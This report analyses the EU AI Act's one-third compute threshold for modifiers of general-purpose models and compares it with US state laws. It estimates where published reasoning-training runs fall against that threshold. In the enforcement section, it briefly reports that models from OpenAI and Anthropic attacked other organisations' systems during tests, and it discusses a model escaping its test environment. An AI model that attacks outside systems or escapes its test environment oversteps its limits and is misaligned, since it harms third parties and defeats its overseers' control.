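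The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. The notification includes an estimate of the compute to two significant figures and explains how the modifier estimated it. Large training runs take planning, so a modifier may have to notify the Commission before training finishes.

Along with the notification, the modifier can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risks, for example because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The modifier must prove this, and the duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify the model, since they reduce a risk that still exists. A modifier therefore couldn't escape the duties just by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

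This early notification is the closest the EU rules come to regulating training itself. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, but the guidelines don't give it a licensing procedure or the power to block a run before it starts.

### Placing a model on the market

A provider's duties depend on whether it places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as supplying the model for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, "in the course of a commercial activity". The provider can be a person, company or public body anywhere in the world, and the supply can be free of charge. The European Commission confirms that an open-source release can count.

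Training a model and keeping it private usually doesn't count as placing it on the market, unless the company uses the model for something essential to a product or service it provides to others, or its internal use affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained a reasoning model well past the one-third threshold and used it to decide on loans would probably be its provider, even if nobody outside the bank ever had access to the model.

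The one-third criterion decides only who is responsible for the model itself, so a modifier below it may still have duties under other parts of the Act. A company that builds the modified model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, and the Act's rules for systems apply regardless of how much compute the modification used. Those rules prohibit some uses, such as harmful manipulation, and set detailed requirements for high-risk ones.

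Free uploads by people without a business are harder to classify. The European Commission lists a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but the legal definition requires a commercial activity. A start-up that publishes a model to attract customers would seem to meet that condition, while a hobbyist probably doesn't. The Commission's guidelines give no test for the cases in between and refer readers to the Blue Guide and case-by-case assessment.

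University groups can also argue that they are exempt, because the Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. But a group that publishes its model under a licence allowing commercial use may find it hard to claim that research was the sole purpose. The Commission doesn't seem eager to apply the Act to such groups. When it chose the 10²³ threshold, it removed several smaller academic and non-profit models from its reference examples because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

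It is also unclear who the provider is when a company builds a product with a model that someone else uploaded without a commercial purpose. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU market, the guidelines treat the company that brings the model into the EU as its provider. They don't cover an uploader who had no commercial purpose and did not exclude the EU market.

### Many small modifications and training services

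Several developers often modify a public model in turn. Open-RS and DeepScaleR, for example, started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained from one of Alibaba's. The guidelines compare a modification with "the original model", but they don't specify whether this means the first model in such a chain or the one the modifier downloaded. They also don't specify whether to add up the modifications made along the way.

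The gap could become large if each modifier adds just under a third of all the compute that the model has had so far. The total then grows by a factor of about 4/3 each time, and after eight modifications it is (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10 times the original. The final model would have had about nine times as much training compute after release as before it, yet no modifier would have crossed the threshold. Today's cheap runs are much too small to make this likely, but the rule as written would allow it.

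Orrick raises a simpler version of the problem, in which one modifier makes several changes over time that together exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't cover this case either. But the firm notes that the guidelines emphasise responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle, and that the Act counts compute cumulatively when classifying systemic-risk models. This makes it risky for a company to split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold.

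Cumulative counting can also leave it unclear who is the provider of a systemic-risk model. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the 10²⁵ level at which the Act presumes a systemic-risk model. But the modifier has used only 22 per cent of the original compute, so the one-third criterion doesn't indicate that they are the provider, and the original developer had nothing to do with the change. The guidelines on modifiers deal only with originals that are already systemic-risk models. The Commission could argue that crossing 10²⁵ is itself a significant change in systemic risk.

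When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own servers, it is unclear which of them is modifying the model. The customer uploads examples, the developer's software does the training, and the new weights usually stay with the developer. In a footnote, the European Commission leaves the question to be decided case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the training is part of its own model's lifecycle and the one-third criterion doesn't apply.

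With open-weight models, the modifier normally controls the weights, so it is easy to tell who is responsible. It is harder when a customer hires a third-party training service to modify the model. The Act covers anyone who "has" a model developed and markets it under their own name, so the customer would normally be responsible. The European Commission adds on the Service Desk that it would consider who had authority over the training, taking contracts into account.

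### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission's main argument for the high threshold is that many European businesses adapt existing models instead of developing their own. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that these businesses shouldn't face undue burdens for small modifications. In its FAQ, the Commission presents the threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

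Compute is also easy to measure. A modifier can estimate it from a rental bill, without running tests or asking a regulator to interpret the results. The Commission similarly wanted a definition of general-purpose models that the many people who have to check their status could apply easily. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, and it plans to keep looking for other criteria.

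Lowering the threshold for ordinary models would also have a limited effect. A company that crossed the lower threshold would have to document its changes, while an open-source modifier would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Thousands more modifiers would have paperwork, and regulators would learn more about what they trained on. But none of these modifiers would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities or assess the risks, because those duties apply only to systemic-risk models.

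The case for a high threshold is weaker for systemic-risk models. The original provider has to assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Commission's reasoning implies that the provider can foresee the effects of modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. That is plausible for training that mostly makes existing skills more reliable, but much less so for distillation from a teacher model that doesn't exist yet.

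### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers that placed a model on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission says this later deadline may also cover a new version released now, if the same provider derived it from an older pre-training run. A downstream modifier probably can't use the later deadline this way, because crossing the one-third threshold makes them the provider of a different model.

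The Commission can now request information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, including a start-up that modifies someone else's model.

In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed this out on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would have limited effect on an open-weight model because others would still have copies.

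CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical dialogues with companies. The office expects to continue these dialogues and to use its formal powers when they prove insufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

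According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal dialogues. This second set concerns the duties that even an open-source modifier would have above the one-third line. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from 11 October, adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

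The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission wants information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some experts think it doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, a modifier could be held responsible for a training experiment that went wrong, even if it hadn't released anything.

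According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction by mid-October 2026. None of the reported requests concerns the one-third criterion, although some of the unnamed recipients may have built their models on other developers' models.

Modifiers estimate their own compute, and those who conclude they are below the threshold don't have to report anything. The AI Office would therefore have to learn about a wrong estimate some other way. Mätzler notes that the Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

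## How does the compute of real runs compare with the one-third criterion?

To estimate their compute, modifiers need to know what to count. This is harder for reasoning training than for ordinary fine-tuning, because much of the compute goes into generating text instead of updating weights.

### What counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a systemic-risk model, it counts a cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Anyone checking whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP also uses the cumulative total.

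The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. This applies even to text the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

| Compute spent on | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
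| Training passes that update the weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training text, including discarded text | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Generating publicly accessible training text | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model or a value network | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Tests, and experiments that only taught the researchers something | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

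The Commission lists the exclusions in the last four rows for the cumulative total. They should also apply to ordinary models, since the definition for those is narrower.

Several of these rules exclude some of the compute used in cheap runs. Wang and colleagues spent $526 on all their Tina experiments, but only the $8 training run for the best model would count towards that model's total. Dang and Ngo trained Open-RS3 well past step 50 but released the version from step 50. The later steps never changed the released weights, so they wouldn't count. The rules also exclude the compute for the second network that SimpleRL trained for PPO.

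The compute used to generate publicly accessible text is excluded, which makes the count for ordinary distillation especially small. Someone who downloads the s1 dataset counts only the compute for fine-tuning, even if the original model is a systemic-risk model. A modifier who generates private traces for such a model has to count the compute used to generate them, but could apparently avoid this by publishing the traces. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer has scraped from the web, but much less for text the modifier generated itself.

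### Whether rollouts count

The annex doesn't mention rollouts. For a systemic-risk model, the compute used to generate them fairly clearly counts, because rollouts are synthetic data, are usually private, and are used by the modifier for training.

For an ordinary model, by contrast, the wording suggests that the compute used to generate rollouts doesn't count. The weights change when the training software runs a finished rollout through the model and works backward. The rollout is generated earlier, often on different chips, and the Commission mentions generating training text only when it explains the cumulative total. Someone could object that there would be no update without the rollout, and that in GRPO even a wrong answer helps set the group's average. But groups whose answers are all right or all wrong change nothing, so it is hard to see how their compute contributes "directly" on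 any reading.

The possible effect of this choice on the total is easy to work out. Training on a token takes about 6P operations, where P is the number of parameters, and generating one takes about 2P. If the modifier trains on a fraction f of the tokens the model generates, the cost per training token is

6P + 2P/f

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Without generation | With generation | Increase |
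|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6P | 8P | 33% |
| Half | 6P | 10P | 67% |
| A quarter | 6P | 14P | 133% |
| A tenth | 6P | 26P | 333% |

Counting rollouts can therefore double the total compute or more, but only if the modifier discards most of them. Counting them would push a run over the threshold only if it was already fairly close.

On-policy distillation adds another uncertainty, because the teacher has to process every attempt to grade it. A teacher with four times as many parameters as the student uses about 8P operations per token on grading, more than the student's own training takes. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but doesn't say whether to count the compute it uses for grading.

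The hardware formula starts from total chip-hours, so it does not separate generating rollouts from updating the model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run on 60 machines, of which 44 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Under the narrower definition, a modifier with that setup would count about 27 per cent of the chip-hours.

### How much text a modifier would need

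For a dense model trained in full, the one-third criterion is in effect a comparison of token counts. One of the annex's examples is a language model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to train it on more than 6 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

The 804,745 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models average 5,355 tokens, so reaching the threshold of 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 billion such examples. DeepSeek trained on its examples two or three times, for a total of 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens, or 0.14 to 0.22 per cent of the threshold. The percentage is the same for a student model of any size, as long as the original developer used 18 trillion tokens.

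LoRA makes the line more distant still. It saves about a third of the arithmetic in training, so a token costs about 4P instead of 6P:

4 · P · D_modification > ⅓ × 6 · P · D_original

D_modification > ½ × D_original

The modifier of the 18-trillion-token model would then need 9 trillion tokens.

Long reasoning traces, by contrast, can make estimates based on token counts too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more. The 6·P·D formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the earlier ones. This compute is small for short texts but grows with length, and the Commission offers the formula only for models in which it is negligible. A trace of tens of thousands of tokens can easily violate that condition, especially in a small model.

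### Published runs against the threshold

The table below compares some of the runs described earlier with a third of the original model's training compute. Most of the starting models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and their thresholds assume that each was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like the annex's example. Qwen2.5-Math had further pre-training on mathematics, so its true thresholds would be somewhat higher.

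The estimates for runs with known chip-hours assume 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, an H100 or H800 performs 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. An A100 performs 5.4 × 10¹⁷, based on the Commission's assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second. The estimates for the two DeepSeek runs on the Qwen model use the token formula instead.

| Run | Starting model | Compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
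|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.001% |
| Open-RS, full 24 hours | 1.5 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5 × 10²² | 0.05% |
| s1's student on all 59,000 examples | 32 billion | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek's distillation from R1 | 32 billion | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.14–0.22% |
| SimpleRL | 7 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.2% |
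| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 1.0–2.1 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.9–3.7% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning test | 32 billion | About 3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 3% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²² | 13% |
| R1's reasoning training | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 16% |

The range for DeepScaleR comes from the two published estimates of its chip-hours. The figure for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning test assumes that all 5 million attempts ran to the maximum length, which is certainly too high, although it leaves out the extra compute for attention.

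The European Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold, and these runs do, by factors of about 6 to more than 90,000. They would still fall below it if their chips had run at full utilisation. Dang and Ngo trained Open-RS on four A40 chips, each with a peak of about 150 trillion operations per second. At full speed for all 24 hours, those chips would have used less than a thousandth of the threshold for Open-RS. VibeThinker-1.5B would reach 25 per cent of its threshold at full utilisation.

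The chip-hours for the reinforcement learning runs include generating rollouts. If rollouts don't count for ordinary models, the true shares are lower than those in the table, so excluding rollouts couldn't put any of these runs above one-third.

Excluding the teacher's compute matters far more. R1's training took about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model. Adding that to the total for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would raise it from about 0.2 per cent of the threshold to about 4.5 times the threshold. The Commission doesn't explain this exclusion, but there are good practical reasons for it. A modifier who uses traces from a closed model such as Gemini can't find out how much compute that model took to train, and a single teacher may have thousands of students. But the exclusion also means that distillation, the method that most plausibly adds new ability to a model, counts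 for very little towards the threshold.

### R1 as a third-party modification

Suppose another company had downloaded DeepSeek V3 and carried out R1's reasoning training itself.

The published cost of V3 is $5.576 million, or about 2.79 million H800-hours at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. The one-third threshold is therefore 929,000 hours. R1's reasoning training took 147,000 hours on the same kind of chip, about 16 per cent of the threshold. Because the chips were the same, converting hours to operations changes the comparison only if they reached a different share of their peak speed in each stage. To exceed the threshold, they would have had to do more than six times as many operations per hour in reasoning training as in pre-training, and generating text normally makes chips less efficient. Even if they had reached a third of their peak in pre-training and an impossible 100 per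 cent in reasoning training, the total would still be just under half the threshold.

A strict count would be even lower. The 147,000 hours include 101,000 for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek then went back to the base model to train R1. Only the last 41,000 hours, about 4 per cent of the threshold, updated the weights that became R1.

So a third party could have turned a base model that scored 15.6 on AIME 2024 into one of the strongest reasoning models of its time while staying well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still have called the change significant, although the training would not have met its own indicator of significance.

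### Small models come closest

R1's training cost $294,000 and reached 16 per cent of its compute threshold, while VibeThinker-1.5B's cost $7,800 and reached 13 per cent. The percentages are close because the threshold for VibeThinker's starting model is about 30 times lower.

The one-third threshold rises with model size, while a small group's budget stays the same. At 50 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, reaching it takes about 31,000 H100-hours and costs $62,000 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with about 650,000 hours and $1.3 million for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. Long reinforcement learning runs on very small models, as in ProRL, are therefore the academic projects most likely to approach the threshold. A group using VibeThinker's recipe with eight times its budget would roughly reach it.

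At the other extreme, distillation that fine-tunes a large, very capable model on a few thousand traces uses a tiny share of the model's original compute, and the share is no bigger for a model ten times larger. The Commission wanted to treat modifications equally regardless of model size, and in this sense it succeeded. But a given budget gets a modifier much closer to the threshold on a weak model than on a strong one, so those who come closest to taking on a provider's duties tend to be modifying the least capable models.

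### INTELLECT-3

The largest well-documented reasoning run by a third party comes from Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for open AI training. Its model INTELLECT-3 started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Senghaas and colleagues report that the training, including several experiments to compare settings, took two months on 512 H200 chips.

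The hardware formula makes this look like a clear case. Two months on 512 chips is about 750,000 chip-hours. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 50 per cent utilisation this would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Z.ai had trained GLM-4.5-Air on 18 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute would be

⅓ × 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

and INTELLECT-3 would be at three times its threshold.

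Counting tokens gives a very different result. The project began with two stages of supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the model went once through about 217 billion tokens, mostly published reasoning traces that others had generated with a later version of R1. The size of the second stage is less clear. It used about 26 billion tokens if its 800 steps were as large as those of the first stage, or about 441 billion if the model went twice through every dataset the company listed for that stage.

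Each reinforcement learning step used 256 problems with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout was up to 65,536 tokens long, for a maximum of 268 million tokens per step. A step took about 1,500 seconds, so a month of training would be about 1,700 steps and at most about 460 billion tokens.

| Stage | Tokens | Share of a 6-trillion-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning stage | 217 billion | 3.6% |
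| Second fine-tuning stage | 26–441 billion | 0.4–7.4% |
| One month of reinforcement learning | Up to 460 billion | Up to 7.7% |
| Total | Up to 1.1 trillion | Up to 19% |

These figures leave out the compute used to compare tokens in attention. The model has 46 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. If its attention is also 4,096 wide, these comparisons take about as many operations over a full-length rollout as everything else combined, and wider attention would take more. But even if the total compute tripled, INTELLECT-3 would stay below the one-third criterion, provided that the original model was trained on around 18 trillion tokens.

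The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 16. Part of the gap comes from the experiments, which the Commission excludes. More comes from the machines that generated rollouts, which outnumbered those that updated the model by almost three to one. The chips also ran far below 50 per cent utilisation for much of the time. To stay within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a modifier using reinforcement learning would have to measure the chips' actual utilisation and leave out the work that doesn't count, rather than multiply the rental bill by a standard utilisation.

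INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, against 84.6 and 61.5 for Z.ai's own post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air. A start-up therefore did better than the original developer's post-training, probably with less than a fifth of the compute that the criterion requires, or perhaps half if attention used a lot of compute. Senghaas and colleagues report that scores were still rising when they stopped training. A company that kept going could eventually cross the one-third threshold with reasoning training alone.

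### Composer 2

One third-party model appears to have crossed the one-third threshold. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2 without naming the base model in its launch announcement. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found an identifier in Cursor's software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson then said that roughly a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

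If that is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly on programming tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated copies of Cursor's product, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web. Training could change all of the weights, and the company ran the work across several regions of the world.

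Robinson gave a rounded figure publicly and didn't explain how he had counted. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger described the reinforcement learning in a post as "a 4x scale-up". He may have meant that the final model took four times the compute of its base, which would match Robinson's figure of a quarter, or that Cursor had used four times as much compute as for its previous model.

Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold. Suppose that Cursor used all its compute for reinforcement learning, that the quarter refers to chip-hours, and that only 27 per cent of Cursor's chips updated the model, as in INTELLECT-3. Cursor's share would then fall from 3 times the original compute to 0.8 times, which is still 2.4 times the threshold. Some of the work was in fact continued pre-training, in which almost all the compute updates the weights.

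Low-precision arithmetic probably pushes the figure up. Cursor trained partly with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which recent chips process much faster than 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation the same whatever its precision, so if Robinson was comparing chip time or money, Cursor's share of the operations may be larger than three quarters.

Composer 2 may also have passed the 10²⁵ line for systemic-risk models. If the final model took four times the compute of its base, the total is

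4 × 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × D_original

and this exceeds 10²⁵ if the base took more than about 13 trillion tokens. Three of the six language models with token counts in the Commission's annex took more than that. Since this question calls for the cumulative total, the compute for the base and for discarded rollouts would all count. Cursor could still argue that a model specialised in programming doesn't match the most advanced models overall.

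In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor would still be a downstream modifier, because permission to use a model doesn't in itself mean that Cursor was acting on Moonshot's behalf.

The training clearly changed the model. In Cursor's own tests, it raised the score on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's engineers, from 36.0 to 61.3, and on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, the score rose from 65.1 to 73.7. But Moonshot reports that its base model scores 73.0 there, so most of that gain may come from how Cursor ran the base model.

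Cursor also addresses the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows performance rising during training both on average and for the best of several attempts. Cursor takes this as evidence that the model learned to solve more problems, rather than just becoming more reliable on those it could already solve. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the tasks are Cursor's own and the number of attempts was probably far smaller than in the academic studies, but it fits the idea that very large runs can do things a $42 run can't.

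Composer 2 probably met the criterion only eight months after the Commission published it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same base with the same recipe, so that model may have met it too. But both come from a well-funded company with its own training software and chips on more than one continent. The case shows that the criterion can catch such a modifier if it discloses enough for others to calculate the ratio. Without the developer's discovery and Robinson's reply, people outside the company would not have known which model to compare Composer 2 with.

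### When nobody knows the original compute

The substitute threshold for models without systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The larger the original model, the more this differs from one third of the compute used to train it.

| Original model | True third (FLOP) | H100-hours to reach it | How many times lower the substitute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 5.5 × 10²² | 31,000 | 1.7 |
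| 7 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 142,000 | 7.6 |
| 32 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 647,000 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 929,000 | 50 |

Under the substitute threshold, R1's reasoning training would have been at almost eight times the threshold instead of 16 per cent of it. If every attempt ran to full length, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would rise from about 3 per cent of its threshold to just below it. INTELLECT-3 could fall above or below the substitute, because its first fine-tuning stage alone comes to about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly half the substitute, and the highest token-based estimate for the whole project is 8 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the substitute.

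The cheapest runs fall below even this substitute threshold. VibeThinker-1.5B would reach 21 per cent of it, DeepScaleR between 3 and 6 per cent, and s1 about 0.04 per cent. The substitute threshold therefore mainly affects projects that cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

It also brings back the unequal treatment that the Commission wanted to avoid with a relative rule. Training on the same examples uses up about 20 times as much of the substitute threshold for a 32-billion-parameter model as for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and modifiers face this difference only because the original developer hasn't published enough information.

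For open-weight models, the missing number is nearly always the amount of training text. A modifier could guess it from similar models, but seldom to within the 30 per cent that the Commission asks for. A lower bound on the original model's compute might be enough in practice. If a third party had done R1's reasoning training on a model with undisclosed compute, it would only have had to show that the original took at least three times as much compute as the modification, which is obvious for a model of V3's size and quality. The guidelines don't specify whether such an argument would be acceptable.

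For a model that only just reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the substitute threshold for systemic-risk models equals one third of the model's actual training compute. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is one fifth of the actual third. Reaching the substitute threshold would take about 13 times the chip-hours of R1's reasoning training, so it does not affect runs that use little compute.

Some modifiers may apply the substitutes when they don't need to. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists a third of 10²³ and a third of 10²⁵ directly below the one-third rule, as if they were the thresholds for all models in each category. A company that relied on this summary while adapting a 32-billion-parameter model would think it became a provider after about 19,000 H100-hours, when the true figure might be nearly 650,000.

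## Do thresholds in United States laws reach cheap modification?

The closest American counterparts to the EU's rules for general-purpose models are three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. All three set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, whichever model a modifier starts from. Reaching it would take about 56 million H100-hours at 50 per cent utilisation and cost $112 million at $2 an hour. R1's reasoning training used about a quarter of 1 per cent of that compute.

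Even so, a small training run could produce a model above the threshold, because all three laws add the compute from later training to that of the original model. If the original is already above 10²⁶ operations, every modified copy is too.

### Three laws with the same line

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 now follow it closely.

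| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

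The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the main date for Illinois. Illinois's requirements for risk frameworks and independent audits start a year later, in January 2028.

The three laws define a "frontier model" in almost the same words. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines it as a general-purpose model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." to an earlier model.

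The Californian law requires a "frontier developer" to publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers facts including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone.

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. California's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to them.

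New York and Illinois add a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. This comes closer to requiring permission than anything in the EU rules, since the ban covers development as well as release. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company can start training without a state review of the model's safety.

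California's legislature did not try to cover every developer that might build a dangerous model. In the findings that precede the law's operative text, it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, which may require further legislation.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three laws with a federal statute, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a federal executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws, and a White House framework that calls for pre-emption. Neither overrides a state law by itself. An agency would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a statute.

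Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the bill would set obligations that vary with a developer's size, and federal bills like it could either replace the state requirements or add to them.

### Whose compute counts

Without a cumulative count of compute, a company could avoid the law by treating training stages as separate models. For example, it might pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then use another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, although neither stage does alone.

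The difficulty arises when a different person does the second stage. Someone who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP ends up with a frontier model and has, in some sense, trained it. If that made them a frontier developer, a hobbyist would have to publish transparency reports, while a start-up that spent $50 million building its own smaller model would not.

California avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ specification. On the natural reading, the cumulative total determines whether a model is a frontier model, but a person is its frontier developer only if their own compute meets the specification.

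A lawyer could still argue that the modifier inherits the original developer's compute, because the definition refers back to the subdivision with the cumulative count. But this broader reading would leave the words "the person has used" with almost no effect. The law also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the term covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a hobbyist with one rented machine is not at the frontier.

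The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause about the person's own compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) doesn't have this clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" that meets the specification.

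The phrase "using computing power" could refer to the compute this person uses, which would give the same result as in California. It could also refer to the model's total compute, in which case anyone who trains a frontier model further would be a frontier developer. The first reading is better supported, because a frontier model exceeds 10²⁶ by definition and the phrase would otherwise add nothing. But Illinois lawmakers could have used California's clearer wording and didn't.

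Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three laws "materially identical". That seems right for the companies it addresses, which train their own frontier models from the start. But the missing clause could matter for someone who modifies another company's model, at least until a court or the state clarifies the point.

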